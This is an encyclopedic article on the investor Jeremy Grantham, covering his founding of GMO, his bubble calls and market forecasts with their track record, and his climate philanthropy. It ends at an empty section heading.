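# Jeremy Grantham: career, market letters, climate philanthropy and writing on AI

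## Who is Jeremy Grantham, and how did he come to found GMO?

Jeremy Grantham (born 1938) is a British investor who has spent nearly all of his career in Boston. In 1977 he co-founded Grantham, Mayo, Van Otterloo & Co., now called GMO, which invests money for clients such as pension funds and endowments in return for a fee. GMO managed more than $78 billion in mid-2026, according to Kiplinger's *Investor Jeremy Grantham on AI Stocks, Long-Term Opportunities*.

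Journalists report Grantham's views mostly because a few of his warnings came true. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him a member in 2014. Its profile, *R. Jeremy Grantham*, attributes his reputation to spotting speculative bubbles while they were still inflating and steering clients away from them, as with Japan in the late 1980s and internet shares in the late 1990s. He has also committed most of his fortune to environmental causes, and since 2022 he has written about AI, first as a market bubble and later also as a possible danger to humanity.

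### From Doncaster to Boston

Grantham grew up in Doncaster, a Yorkshire coal-mining town, in a wartime household headed by his Quaker grandfather. He attributes his frugality to Yorkshire, the war and the Quakers. He failed nearly all his A-levels, the English school-leaving exams (Harvard Business School, 2025), but still studied economics at the University of Sheffield. He worked briefly as a travelling salesman, then joined the oil company Royal Dutch Shell as an economist working on Latin America. He left for Harvard Business School, where he earned his MBA in 1966.

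Grantham worked in management consulting before he went into investing. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Ted Seides, transcribed by Buyside Digest as *Jeremy Grantham*, he recalled trying for a job at the brokerage Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, panicking when nothing came of it, and falling back on consulting. He and two classmates had spent 60 days of one summer studying the lawn and garden trade for a client. All three then joined large consulting firms, and over lunch they compared what each firm had on file about that trade. They were startled by how little there was. Within a week Grantham wanted to leave, but it took him 18 months to do so.

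Grantham chose his next field by looking at which of his classmates were having the most fun. They were the ones in investment, where there was a small boom in the shares of tiny companies. He found a job at Keystone Custodian Funds, a Boston firm that ran mutual funds (pools of many savers' money), at a salary 50 percent higher than his old one.

RealClearMarkets' *How Grantham Nearly Lost It All, Became Value Investor* (2026) describes Grantham's early infatuation with speculative small companies, which lost him money and taught him lessons he kept for the rest of his career. He also noticed that people in the investment business had tested very little. He told Harvard Business School that they worked by rules of thumb and that there was "not even a semi-science" of what ought to create value.

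### Batterymarch

About eight months after arriving at Keystone, Grantham proposed to its research director, Dean LeBaron, that they start a firm. According to Institutional Investor's 2014 profile, *Jeremy Grantham*, he persuaded LeBaron over a few weeks, and by the middle of 1969 the two had left with a colleague, Richard Mayo, to found Batterymarch Financial Management. But Grantham told Seides that LeBaron wavered and turned the proposal down, then announced that he would start a firm of his own and asked Grantham to work for him. In a brief memoir published by his friend Rob Arnott (2025, *Adventures of The OG Quant*), LeBaron writes that he started the firm "with a few kindred souls" and names neither Grantham nor Mayo.

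Batterymarch practised value investing, which means buying shares that look cheap relative to what the company earns or owns, in the belief that other investors have undervalued them. The most common measure is the price-to-earnings ratio, or P/E, which is the share price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. A $30 share in a company that earns $2 a share has a P/E of 15. Value investors mostly look for shares with low P/Es.

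This was unfashionable around 1970, when institutions wanted the "Nifty Fifty", a group of large, admired growth companies such as IBM, Kodak and Coca-Cola. Grantham and Mayo bought dredging contractors and clutch makers instead. Hardly any other professional investors followed such companies, so their managers would talk to the two men for hours. The other shareholders were often friends and family of the founders. By Grantham's own recollection decades later, the portfolio beat the market in six of eight years, tied once and lost once, with an average lead of six percentage points a year. He and LeBaron both wanted the credit for this record.

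### The 1971 index proposal

An index is a list of shares used to represent a whole market, such as the S&P 500, which covers 500 large American companies. An index fund holds the shares on the list, or a representative sample of them, without trying to pick the better ones, so it trades little and costs little to run.

Grantham traces his version of the idea to a Harvard Business School class in 1971. He and LeBaron sat in the back row while students debated which of several investment firms should get a client's money. It struck him that the choice mattered less than it seemed, because investing against other investors is a zero-sum game. He compares it to poker, where players can only win from one another and each also pays for a seat. People at the bar who own a slice of the whole game, and pay almost nothing for it, must do better than the players as a group.

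As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the market returns 8 percent in a year. Active investors as a group own the market, so they earn 8 percent before costs. In those days commissions ran at about 1 percent of each trade and management fees at another 1 percent a year. If the two together cost the group 2 percent, it keeps 6 percent, while an index fund with costs of 0.1 percent keeps 7.9 percent. The average active investor therefore trails the index fund however skilled the group is, though not every active investor necessarily does.

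This is why Grantham, who made his living picking shares, could propose a product that picks none. The academic case for indexing rested on the theory of efficient markets, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know, so nobody can reliably pick better than anyone else. Grantham disagreed, telling Institutional Investor that the market was "gloriously inefficient" but that indexing still made sense for a pension fund the size of General Motors'. A small firm buying obscure dredging companies could still hope to beat the market, but a fund that large has to spread its money over so many managers that it ends up owning close to the whole market and paying all their fees.

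The magazine also wrote that his thinking was very different from that of John Bogle, whose firm Vanguard launched the first index mutual fund for ordinary savers, but this seems exaggerated. Bogle (2017), in *Acceptance Remarks*, called efficient-market theory an unreliable basis for indexing and admitted that he had never heard of it when he started his fund. His case for indexing had been that the S&P 500 beat the average share fund by 1.6 percentage points a year over 30 years.

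Almost nobody bought the Batterymarch product. According to a history of indexing quoted on Mutual Fund Observer, the firm found no takers until 1973 and landed its first client in December 1974. In between, the trade magazine *Pensions & Investments* gave it a "Dubious Achievement Award". Arnott's account conflicts with this history, because he dates LeBaron's first index funds to four years before Vanguard's, or about 1972. Bogle did little better at first, raising $11.3 million in 1976 when he had hoped for $250 million.

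Grantham's biography on GMO's *Board of Directors* page credits him with recommending commercial indexing in 1971 and adds that this is "one of several claims to being first". That caveat is justified, because the bank Wells Fargo ran an index fund that year with $6 million from the pension fund of the luggage maker Samsonite. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, dates the fund's debut to 1 July 1971. Zweig's *Birth of the Index Mutual Fund* explains that the fund began by holding equal amounts of every company, which required constant trading to keep the amounts equal as prices moved. Later it switched to the S&P 500. American National Bank in Chicago followed soon after Wells Fargo and had about $300 million in index funds by June 1975. Arnott credits Wells Fargo's Bill Fouse and American National's Rex Sinquefield as co-inventors, though he adds that until the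 late 1970s LeBaron managed more index money than Fouse, Sinquefield and Bogle combined.

Batterymarch therefore had a fair claim to the idea of indexing and, for some years, to the largest share of a very small business. Grantham had expected indexing to take over the market within a few years. By his reckoning, it took about 30 years to get going and now accounts for more than half of the market. He still admires indexing, but worries that if everyone indexed, nobody would be left to work out what a share is worth. He suggested to Seides that a very small tax on all shares might one day have to pay for 10,000 analysts to do that work.

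### The split, and GMO

Grantham told Buyside Digest and Seides that he fell out with LeBaron over "the distribution of loot and intellectual credit". He and Mayo sold their partnership shares, and Grantham used to joke that LeBaron kept the name while they kept the portfolio. In 1977 the two set up GMO with Eyk Van Otterloo, a former colleague from Keystone. They took four or five of the staff with them and stayed in the same building.

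GMO beat the market in each of its first nine years, by an average of eight points according to Grantham, and beat Batterymarch too. But LeBaron attracted far more client money. Arnott says Batterymarch managed $40 billion by the mid-1980s, with only about 40 employees. GMO managed $65 million in December 1978, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Jeremy Grantham*. Its founders considered $250 million a lot, because a fund that buys very small companies soon runs out of shares to buy, so they turned clients away. LeBaron sold Batterymarch to the financial firm Legg Mason in 1995, according to the introduction to his interview in *Being First Is Best* (Towle, Baker, Chincarini and colleagues, 2013).

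The GMO partners mildly irritated each other and solved the problem by splitting the firm into three divisions. Van Otterloo ran foreign shares, which few American managers bought at the time. Mayo kept the original portfolio of American value shares. Grantham started a quantitative division, which chose shares by formula.

He gave a computer the characteristics that he and his colleagues looked for in a good share, then examined its selections. Some of the early ones were terrible. Each time, they worked out why a bad share had been included and tightened the formula. After a few months, the computer's portfolio matched 90 percent of the one they had picked by hand, and the 10 percent that differed did just as well as their own picks. They then applied the same model to growth shares, small companies, property trusts and eventually emerging markets.

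Grove Atlantic's page for Grantham's memoir, *The Making of a Permabear* (2026), describes GMO as the first firm to use a computer for investment analysis. That is hard to reconcile with Arnott's description of LeBaron as among the first to choose shares by computer. Grantham himself claims less. He told the podcast *Excess Returns* (*Full Transcript*) that GMO's first minicomputer filled a room and gave the firm an edge for two or three years, until everyone else bought one.

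GMO began to run asset allocation portfolios in 1988, according to its *Investment Teams* page. Asset allocation means deciding how much to hold in shares, bonds and cash, and in which countries, rather than which companies to buy. GMO approached it using mean reversion, the idea most closely associated with Grantham, which is the tendency of prices, valuations and profits to drift back to their long-run average after moving far above or below it. As a young man, he had built indices of small and value shares by hand and seen each group come into favour and then fall out of it.

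Competition keeps a company's profit margin, its profit as a share of sales, from staying very high or very low. High margins attract rivals, who cut prices until margins shrink. When an industry loses money, investors leave until supply runs short and margins recover. P/Es also rise and fall with investors' mood. Changes in margins and P/Es compound because a company's value equals its sales times its margin times its P/E. A company with $100 million of sales, a 10 percent margin and a P/E of 30 is worth $300 million. If its margin falls to 7 percent and its P/E to 20, it is worth $140 million with the same sales.

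The ordinary P/E can mislead because it uses a single year's profit. In a recession, profits may fall faster than prices, making shares look expensive when they are cheap. The Shiller P/E, named after the economist Robert Shiller and also called CAPE, avoids this by dividing the market's price by its average inflation-adjusted profit over the past ten years.

### His roles, and who runs the firm now

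Published biographies give Grantham different titles. Institutional Investor called him chief investment strategist in 2014, as does RMI's undated biography, *Jeremy Grantham*. By September 2020, the programme for GMO's *Climate Change Event* (2020) listed him as "long-term investment strategist", so his title changed between those dates. He still holds the later title.

Sources differ on Grantham's role on GMO's board. The University of Sheffield, writing about a speech he gave in 2019, introduces him as GMO's chairman. The 2020 programme and *Jeremy Grantham*, a profile from Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, list him only as a board member. These descriptions could all be right, since a chairman is also a member. GMO's own board page, which seems the best authority, lists him as chairman, a partner and a member of the Asset Allocation team.

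Scott Hayward, not Grantham, runs GMO as chief executive. Hayward joined from another asset manager in 2017. Ben Inker, who has been at GMO since leaving Yale in 1992, and John Thorndike, who arrived in 2015, lead the Asset Allocation team. George Sakoulis oversees all the investment teams. Grantham belongs to the Asset Allocation team but does not lead it, so the views he gives in interviews can differ from how GMO invests its clients' money. The board also includes Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley.

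### The memoir

*The Making of a Permabear*, which Grantham wrote with Edward Chancellor, a financial historian and former GMO colleague, came out on 13 January 2026. The 416-page book covers his Quaker upbringing, early losses, indexing and GMO. It then describes the clients who left him in the late 1990s, one of whom called him "dangerously persuasive and totally wrong", and his alarm about the environment.

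A permabear is someone who expects markets to fall whatever the conditions. Grantham told Excess Returns that he meant the title as a joke and wanted inverted commas around the word, but was outvoted. He thinks quite a few readers have missed the joke.

James Grant reviewed Grantham's book for *The Wall Street Journal*, and The Capital Spectator's *Book Bits* (2026) reprints the opening of his review. Grant calls Grantham a "principled, value-minded, dogmatic nonconformist" and concludes that he is not a permabear at all, since he turns bullish when prices are low enough. Grantham said he particularly liked the word "dogmatic". The *Financial Times* review was slightly cooler. In the lines reprinted by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, its reviewer found the book often insightful and droll, and detected humility "for all the back-patting". Publishers and booksellers choose such extracts to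 sell copies, so they may leave out harsher passages.

In April 2025, Harvard Business School named Grantham one of five winners of its Alumni Achievement Award, the school's highest honour. Dean Srikant Datar presented the awards at that spring's commencement. The school cited Grantham's part in the early history of indexing and asset allocation, his record on bubbles, and the environmental foundation he set up in 1997.

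## How does Grantham judge markets, and how have his calls turned out?

Most of the calls that Harvard Business School honoured Grantham for appeared in GMO's quarterly letters to clients. Outsiders read the letters too, because anyone could sign up for free, according to a longtime reader in My Money Blog's *GMO Asset Return Forecasts vs. Actual Returns 2011-2018*. Advisor Perspectives' *Jeremy Grantham's Warnings to Investors* (2009) says that no other investment letter drew as many readers as Warren Buffett's annual letter, but gives no figures.

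Grantham's letters also covered subjects other than markets. In *What a Decade*, Grantham (2010) described a walking holiday in Patagonia, attacked the Supreme Court for letting companies spend without limit on politics, and listed lessons from the past ten years, including that Barack Obama "is not a miracle worker!" Two quarters later, in *2Q 2010 GMO Quarterly Letter*, Grantham (2010) included a five-minute guide to global warming among essays on shares and pensions. The reviewer in Financial Advisor's *Grantham* knew of no more entertaining "grouch, grump and grinch" in financial commentary.

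Grantham handed the leadership of GMO's asset allocation team to Ben Inker in 2009, and colleagues later took over the letter too. Inker was writing in it by the third quarter of 2020, when it appeared as GMO's *Value*. Grantham now publishes his own pieces as Viewpoints, a series of occasional papers.

### The two-sigma test

GMO calls a market a bubble when its price rises two standard deviations, or "two sigma", above its long-run trend after inflation. The standard deviation measures how widely prices usually scatter around that trend. If they scattered randomly in a bell curve, they would be that far above trend in about one year out of 44. In GMO's *Let The Wild Rumpus Begin* (2022), Grantham said it actually happens once every 35 years and blamed the difference on investors getting carried away. He admits that the threshold is arbitrary.

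GMO searched the price histories of every asset class with good data and found more than 300 two-sigma moves. In over 90 percent of cases, the price returned to its old trend. In the rest, which Grantham calls paradigm shifts, it stayed away for decades. Most of these exceptions have an obvious cause. Oil had a trend price of about $23 a barrel in today's money for 70 years and left it for good after 1970. Property sometimes stayed expensive where zoning rules kept builders out. A few developing share markets also moved to a higher level. *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026) attributes India's shift to its economy becoming more capitalist. Grantham found no exceptions among large developed share markets in the past 100 years.

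This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The rule has no deadline, so a bubble that has not yet deflated can never count against it. Grantham points out that the US market has still not returned to trend from its December 2021 peak. Many of the 300 moves presumably also overlap, since related assets tend to boom together.

Grantham calls the most extreme bubbles "superbubbles". In January 2022 he set the threshold at three sigma and counted five earlier ones: US shares in 1929 and 2000, Japanese shares and property in 1989, and US housing in 2006. By August, *Entering the Superbubble's Final Act* (Grantham, 2022) had lowered the threshold to 2.5 sigma without giving a reason. He had also put the chance of a three-sigma event, if outcomes were as random as coin tosses, at about one in 100. The correct figure is about one in 740, and even 2.5 sigma is about one in 160, so the sigma labels are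 less exact than they look.

### The seven-year forecast and double counting

GMO values a market by applying a normal P/E to a normal profit margin. In February 2010, according to Bloomberg's *Grantham's 'Horrifically Early' Calls Challenge GMO* (2010), Grantham used a P/E of about 15 and an average margin to value the S&P 500 at 850, when it stood at 1,105. To forecast returns, GMO assumes that margins and P/Es will move from current levels to normal ones over seven years, then calculates the resulting annual return after inflation. An earlier version of the forecast used ten years.

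The invented company described earlier, for example, lost 53 percent of its value, falling from $300 million to $140 million, when its margin fell from 10 percent to 7 percent and its P/E from 30 to 20, with no change in sales. Over seven years, that is a loss of about 10.3 percent a year. A real forecast would also include dividends and sales growth, which reduce the loss.

The same figures illustrate Grantham's complaint that markets "double count". If the lower margin and P/E are the normal ones, the company is worth $140 million from the start, or 14 times the $10 million it earns at its peak. A sensible buyer pays a low P/E when margins are high, because the profits will not last. In the example, investors instead pay 30 times earnings, putting a high multiple on profits that are already too high.

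Grantham told a Morningstar conference in 2009 that price-earnings ratios and profit margins should move in opposite directions, yet had a positive correlation of 0.32. "The market can't even get the sign right," he said. Investors made the mistake in the other direction at the bottom of the 1974 slump, when they paid only 7.5 times profits that the recession had already sharply reduced.

In *How to Spot a Market Bubble*, an interview with Benz and Lefkovitz (2024), he went further and said that the four highest P/Es in history came just before the four worst economic setbacks. He included 2008 among the four, but in January 2022 he had described US shares before that crash as badly overpriced and "not a bubble", so the pattern is probably less neat than he made it sound.

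The forecast depends on what GMO assumes is normal. If margins or P/Es settle at a permanently higher level, the forecast will be too low year after year. GMO now makes some allowance for this by publishing its *7-Year Asset Class Real Return Forecasts* (2026) in two versions, one in which cash normally earns 1.3 percent a year above inflation and one in which it only matches inflation.

### Why mispricing lasts

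Investors can see that a market is absurdly expensive and still not sell enough to bring prices down. Grantham blames career risk, the danger that a money manager will lose the job for differing from the crowd, even if events later prove the manager right. He reckons that institutional clients will be patient for about three years, and a market can stay overpriced for longer than that.

Grantham's favourite evidence is a poll of 1,200 investment professionals, taken when the US market's P/E was 31. He asked whether a drop in the P/E to below 17.5 within ten years would guarantee a major bear market, meaning a long and deep fall in prices, and all of them said yes. All but seven also expected such a drop, yet their firms were still telling clients to buy. The results are Grantham's own account of what audiences told him, but they fit what he says about incentives.

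The risk of being fired grows with the size of the decision. Advisor Perspectives reported that Grantham thinks few people get fired for choosing the wrong insurance company's shares, but that choosing cash over shares is "the killer". GMO faces this risk too. For 19 of the 20 years to 2009, its standard asset allocation accounts kept half their money in global shares because that made the funds easier to sell. Inker told Bloomberg that if GMO was too aggressive and got it wrong, "we run the risk of being fired."

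Grantham expects prices to return to fair value, but he doesn't expect to know when. He compares them to feathers thrown off a roof in a hurricane, which may land three blocks away or in Maine but all come down.

### Japan and the dot-com years

Grantham spotted the bubble in Japanese shares in 1986, according to Institutional Investor's 2014 profile. GMO sold all its Japanese holdings in 1987, when they cost more than 40 times earnings, against a previous record of 25. Japan then made up over 40 percent of the index clients used to judge GMO's foreign portfolio, so holding none of it was a very large bet. The price-to-earnings ratio rose to 65, and GMO trailed badly until the market peaked at the end of 1989. In GMO's *Waiting for the Last Dance* (2021), Grantham wrote that the firm stayed out for three years after the peak and made good money overall. Japanese shares took about 35 years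 to regain their peak.

GMO was early again in the United States. In late 1997 the S&P 500 passed its 1929 record of 21 times earnings. Where clients let it choose, the firm sold US shares and bought property trusts and inflation-protected government bonds. The S&P then rose to 35 times earnings. GMO lost half its asset allocation business, and its total assets fell from $31 billion in 1998 to $20 billion in 2001. Bloomberg reports a 45 percent fall in the late 1990s, probably measured between different dates.

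By the end of 2002 the S&P had dropped 40 percent and technology shares 73 percent. Clients came back, and GMO's mutual funds took in a net $12.9 billion in 2003 and 2004.

GMO had also published a ten-year forecast as the bubble was peaking, dated 31 December 1999. Grantham printed it beside the results in *What a Decade*:

| Asset class | Forecast, % a year after inflation | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
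| US property trusts | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| Emerging-market shares | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Emerging-market debt | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| US inflation-protected bonds | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| US government debt | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Small foreign companies | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Foreign bonds | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Small US companies | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| US Treasury bills | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Developed foreign shares | 0.4 | -1.4 |
| S&P 500 | -1.9 | -3.5 |

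A return of minus 1.9 percent a year amounts to a loss of about 17 percent over ten years, and minus 3.5 percent a year to a loss of about 30 percent. Few forecasters in 1999 expected any loss. GMO put the odds of ranking the eleven assets this well by luck at one in 550,000.

CXO Advisory, an outside research site, was less impressed in *GMO's Stunningly Accurate Forecast?* It confirmed that the forecasts closely matched the results, with a correlation of 0.94. But it objected that GMO had chosen to advertise this forecast after seeing how it turned out, and had not published enough of the others to show whether it was typical. It also thought random ranking was too easy a test, and that GMO should compare itself with other professionals or a simple formula. These are good objections, and GMO's forecasts over the following decade support them.

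### From the housing bubble to March 2009

Grantham called the world's markets a "global bubble" in April 2007 and advised clients to move to cash in January 2008, according to a news story on his letter *Reinvesting When Terrified*. In July 2007 he predicted that half of all hedge funds and at least one major US bank would fail, Kinnel (2008) recalled in *Grantham*. He warned about US housing in *Fortune* in September 2007, months before the financial crisis broke.

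In *Jeremy Grantham's 1Q 2009 letter*, dated May 2009, Grantham (2009) called the crash "the most widely predicted surprise in the history of finance". He had considered it nearly certain that profit margins, US and British house prices, and the prices of risky assets would all fall. Only British house prices had held up, and he was confident that they would fall too, writing that they "will do their duty". That doesn't seem to have happened, since in January 2022 he still listed Britain among the countries where houses cost more, relative to income, than in the United States.

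GMO had learned from the 1990s to resist the market less. Grantham said in Institutional Investor's *GMO's Mean Reversion Strategy Is Tested in Today's Market* (2016) that the firm had seen the 2008 crash coming but "didn't fight it as hard that time". When the crash came, its most flexible fund, Benchmark-Free Allocation, had only 18 percent in shares. But other GMO managers ignored him. The firm's Emerging Country Debt Fund kept its risky bonds and lost 33 percent in 2008, and the Massachusetts state pension system fired GMO in April 2009. The fund gained 50 percent in 2009, which brought it back to about where it had been before the loss.

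Grantham's best-known call was to buy shares near the market's low in 2009. *Reinvesting When Terrified* (Grantham, 2009) came out on 10 March, within days of that low. In it he valued the S&P 500 at 900, about 30 percent above its price, and expected shares to return 10 to 13 percent a year after inflation for seven years. He thought investors who had wisely held cash would be too frightened to invest it, so he recommended a written plan with a few large purchases at prices set in advance. He saw an even chance that the index would fall below 600. GMO had already been buying since the previous October.

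GMO moved money into shares but followed the plan only in part. Grantham later told Institutional Investor, "We didn't take our own advice." By July 2009 the S&P was above 900 and he thought it too expensive again. He calls those five months "my very short life as a bull".

### The long wait

The 2010s went badly for GMO. At the end of 2009, it forecast that shares in large US companies would return 1.3 percent a year after inflation over seven years. The S&P 500, which Grantham had valued at 850 that winter, was near 4,700 by January 2022. In May 2011, *Time To Be Serious (and probably too early) Once Again* (Grantham, 2011) told readers to take less risk and warned them to "be prepared to be early!" The S&P more than tripled over the next decade.

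Institutional Investor reported in 2016 that Benchmark-Free Allocation, by then GMO's largest strategy at $27.3 billion, had returned 0.8 percent a year over three years. Milwaukee County's pension fund had withdrawn its $65 million, and Orange County's had put GMO on a watch list. Matthew McLennan, who ran value investing at another firm, told the magazine that mean reversion "might not work as clearly as it did in the past". GMO (2016) replied in its first-quarter letter that asset prices still swung much more than the underlying businesses and economies, and that value investing would stop working only if that changed. This defends mean reversion over an unspecified long run, but it doesn't explain why the seven-year forecasts were so far off.

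That year, Grantham conceded in *Not With A Bang But A Whimper* that people like himself who study bubbles had come to see them too often. He wrote that the US market was "not a classic bubble, not even close", and expected prices to fall back slowly and only part of the way, with very low returns. He was right that no crash was coming but wrong about the returns.

GMO's official forecast became more pessimistic. At the end of 2017, GMO expected large US shares to lose 4.4 percent a year after inflation for seven years, according to Investment Week's *'Everything looks expensive or horribly expensive'*. The S&P 500 more than doubled over that period, before inflation.

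Clients kept leaving GMO, whose assets had reached $155 billion in 2007. Assets were $107 billion in early 2010, recovered to $117 billion in 2014 and dropped to $99 billion in mid-2016. The magazine's reporter, Tom Eckett, put them at $77 billion in early 2018. They were about $63 billion in March 2024 and, by Kiplinger's figure, more than $78 billion in mid-2026, half the peak. Rising markets normally increase a fund manager's assets even without new money, so the withdrawals must have been heavy.

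### The superbubble letters

Grantham warned about US shares again in June 2020 and in January 2021, when he described "a fully-fledged epic bubble" in *Waiting for the Last Dance*. Bloomberg's *Grantham Renews 'Epic Bubble' Warning After Stocks' Record Year* reported that GMO's clients were by then frustrated with the returns of its flagship fund. Grantham's best guess was that the bubble could last until late spring or early summer 2021 at most, but it lasted until the end of the year.

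The letter of January 2022, *Let The Wild Rumpus Begin*, came out about two weeks after the peak. Since there are so few superbubbles to learn from, Grantham relied on three signs that he thought had preceded the earlier ones. The first was crazy speculation, and his examples included a cryptocurrency that began as a joke and rose nearly 300-fold. The second was that prices accelerated to two or three times their usual rate of climb. The third was that the riskiest shares started to fall while the biggest companies kept rising. He wrote that all three had happened and that the trend value of the S&P was about 2,500, which meant a fall of 47 percent from 4,700.

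The index fell about 25 percent between January and October 2022. A summer rally won back 58 percent of its losses, but in August Grantham pointed out that similar rallies had come before the worst declines of 1930, 1973 and 2000, and wrote that "the worst is yet to come". Daniel (2022) reported in *One of Wall Street's best bubble spotters says we're still in the* that he also conceded that if the bear market was already over, the parallel with earlier superbubbles would be "completely broken". His August warning was wrong, since shares fell only a little further and then recovered, which he attributes to the arrival of ChatGPT. In his January letter he had timed the fall very well but predicted one about twice as large.

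In late 2020, GMO launched a fund that let it bet against the bubble without predicting exactly when it would end. The fund bought cheap value shares and bet against expensive growth shares, so it could profit whether the market as a whole rose or fell. By January 2022, this position was the largest risk in GMO's Benchmark-Free Allocation portfolio.

### Is he a permabear?

GMO colleagues were calling Grantham a "perma-bear" by 2009. The serious objection behind the nickname is that a warning without a date is very hard to refute, because markets always fall eventually. While they wait for the fall, investors who believe the warning may miss gains larger than the loss they avoid.

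Grantham replies that he has often been bullish. In a footnote to his August 2022 letter, he cites March 2009, his denial of a bubble in 2016, and a January 2018 paper that prepared readers for a sharp rise in prices. In Morningstar's *Equities Cheap Only 10% of the Time*, he complained that Americans overlooked that he had been "a roaring bull on emerging markets" because they only think about US shares. All this is true and shows that the nickname is wrong, but it doesn't answer the point about dates.

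Grantham argues that an investor can recognise a bubble but can't time its end, because great bull markets turn when conditions are still very good and only slightly worse than the day before. He thinks anyone who insists on calling the exact top will never dare to call a bubble, and will be caught in every crash. So in January 2021 he set himself a looser test, under which a bearish call succeeds if "sooner or later" an investor is glad to have been out of the market, having saved money and avoided some risk along the way.

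His calls on Japan and the dot-com bubble pass this test, but his 2020 call had not passed it by the end of 2022. He said, without giving a date, that "sooner or later" it would pay to have been out of the market since midsummer 2020, when the S&P 500 was at about 3,100. At its low in October 2022 the index was at about 3,600, so someone who sold in midsummer 2020 and bought back in at that low would still have paid more than they sold for.

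The seven-year forecasts are a better test of his method, because they have dates and numbers. They did very well from 2000 and badly from 2010, at least for US shares. In *Waiting for the Last Dance*, Grantham admitted that a perfect record on two or three big events is less convincing than a longer one. He also sympathised with clients who can't tell a patient manager from one whose judgment has failed.

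## Why did he commit most of his fortune to the environment, and what has it paid for?

Though best known for his views on markets, Grantham wrote in *The Great Paradox of the U.S. Market!* (2024) that for 15 years he had spent 90 percent of his time on "underrecognized long-term problems". He means chiefly climate change, scarce resources, toxic chemicals and falling birth rates.

Family trips, including one deep into the jungles of Borneo, inspired Grantham and his wife, Hannelore, to begin giving to environmental causes, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Investing Prophet Jeremy Grantham Takes Aim at Climate Change*. In 1997 they set up the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment. Grantham describes himself in those years as apolitical or, if anything, a liberal Republican. The 2000 US election changed him, because climate became a partisan issue and the skill and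 funding of right-wing propaganda surprised him. By 2011 he was protesting outside the White House against Keystone XL, a planned oil pipeline from Canada. Police took his daughter to jail with dozens of other activists.

His reasoning resembles his account of bubbles, in which fund managers see a crash coming but find it too risky to act on it early. He thinks companies ignore damage that is far enough in the future. "Anything that happens to a corporation over 25 years out doesn't exist for them," he told the magazine. A company that wants 10 percent a year on its money does indeed value $100 of damage 25 years from now at about $9 today, and the same damage 50 years from now at less than $1. In his July 2011 quarterly letter, GMO's *Resource Limitations 2*, he called capitalism "brilliant at the short end" and "plain dangerous at the very long end". He therefore wants strong regulation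 and doesn't expect companies to restrain themselves.

### The pledge

In January 2019 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Grantham would devote 98 percent of his net worth, or about $1 billion, to fighting climate change. *Legendary investor has $1b plan to fight climate change* (Zander, 2019) repeated the news on 18 January, though some later accounts date the pledge to August.

That year the couple also joined the Giving Pledge, whose members promise at least half their wealth to charity. In *Jeremy and Hanne Grantham* (Grantham and Grantham, 2019), they told the other members that they had come "to beg" them to spend more on nature. By their figures, climate and nature received only 2 percent of philanthropic money.

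The Grantham Centre for Sustainable Futures, a Sheffield institute that Grantham funds, described the pledge as "a further $1 billion" in *Jeremy Grantham gives 1 billion to climate action*. This is probably misleading, because most of the billion was apparently already in the Granthams' two charities. Inside Philanthropy's *Eight Things to Know About a Legendary British Investor's Climate-Focused Philanthropy* put the 2019 assets of the foundation at $640 million and those of the Grantham Environmental Trust at $281 million.

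Five members of the family are the foundation's trustees. According to the Grantham Foundation's *About* page, outsiders hold the majority at the Trust: the heads of The Nature Conservancy, the World Wildlife Fund in the US, the conservation group Rare, and RMI, which works on clean energy. They are independent of the family, but its foundation has funded two of their organizations, giving RMI $1.2 million and Rare $100,000 in 2024.

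### What the foundation does with its money

The Grantham Foundation's tax filing for 2024 lists assets of $782.1 million, and Grantable's *The Jeremy and Hannelore Grantham* lists $467.7 million for the Trust. Together the foundation and the Trust held about $1.25 billion, over a third more than in 2019, despite the grants they had made in between.

The foundation alone made grants of $67.0 million in 2024. Some of this may not have been Grantham's money, because the foundation received $28.8 million from other donors that year, nearly all of it from the Quadrature Climate Foundation in London. US tax rules required the Grantham Foundation to pay out $40.6 million for the year. It paid out $71.9 million, including research contracts and overheads, but $13.3 million of that counted toward the 2023 requirement.

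The Grantham Foundation's *Clean Firm Energy* page lists six areas of work:

- clean energy that is available around the clock
- agriculture
- toxicity
- carbon removal
- climate stabilization
- "raising ambition", which means paying universities and advocacy groups

The foundation expects the atmosphere to hold about 2 trillion tons of excess carbon dioxide by the time emissions reach net zero. It looks for methods that could remove it for less than $100 a ton. Even at $100 a ton, removing all of it would cost $200 trillion.

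The largest grants from Grantham's foundation in 2024 were $4.5 million to Conservation International and $4.1 million to the Foundation for International Law for the Environment in Amsterdam. Its grants to campaign groups that year included $1.2 million to the Environmental Defense Fund and $500,000 to 350.org, which opposes fossil fuels. From 2006 to 2012 it also paid for the Grantham Prize, a $75,000 award for environmental journalism.

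The Grantham Foundation also invests in climate technology. Ordinary venture capitalists avoid inventions whose benefits go to everyone, or which need climate laws that don't exist yet. According to its *Investing* page, the foundation looks for these inventions and sometimes pays for a company's first experiment. The Trust has its own vehicle for such deals, Neglected Climate Opportunities LLC.

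At the end of 2024 the foundation had about $2 million each in Fervo Energy, which develops geothermal power, and Zap Energy, which works on nuclear fusion. It lists most of its start-ups at what it paid for them, so it is too early to say how they have done. Among the exceptions, a stake in the battery maker QuantumScape that had cost $3.6 million was worth $0.4 million, while one in Indigo Technologies had risen from $8.3 million to $18.5 million.

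Judging by the names in the filing, most of the foundation's money is in general venture capital and hedge funds, which are meant to earn more to give away. Its largest fund holding is a GMO fund with "Amplified Equity Dislocation" in its name, apparently a magnified version of the bet against expensive growth shares that GMO launched in 2020. The holding had cost the foundation $57.2 million and was worth $48.5 million, so Grantham's charity can gain or lose money on his market calls.

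The foundation also owns part of GMO's Climate Change Fund, which GMO started in April 2017 "after eight years of nagging" from Grantham. The fund invests in companies and commodities that should profit as the world gives up fossil fuels. At the end of 2024 the foundation's stake was worth 21 percent less than it had cost. In March 2024 Grantham had blamed interest rates for the weakness of such shares, which he called "real bargains". Nearly all the cost of a solar or wind farm comes at the start, so higher rates hurt these businesses more than most.

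### The university institutes

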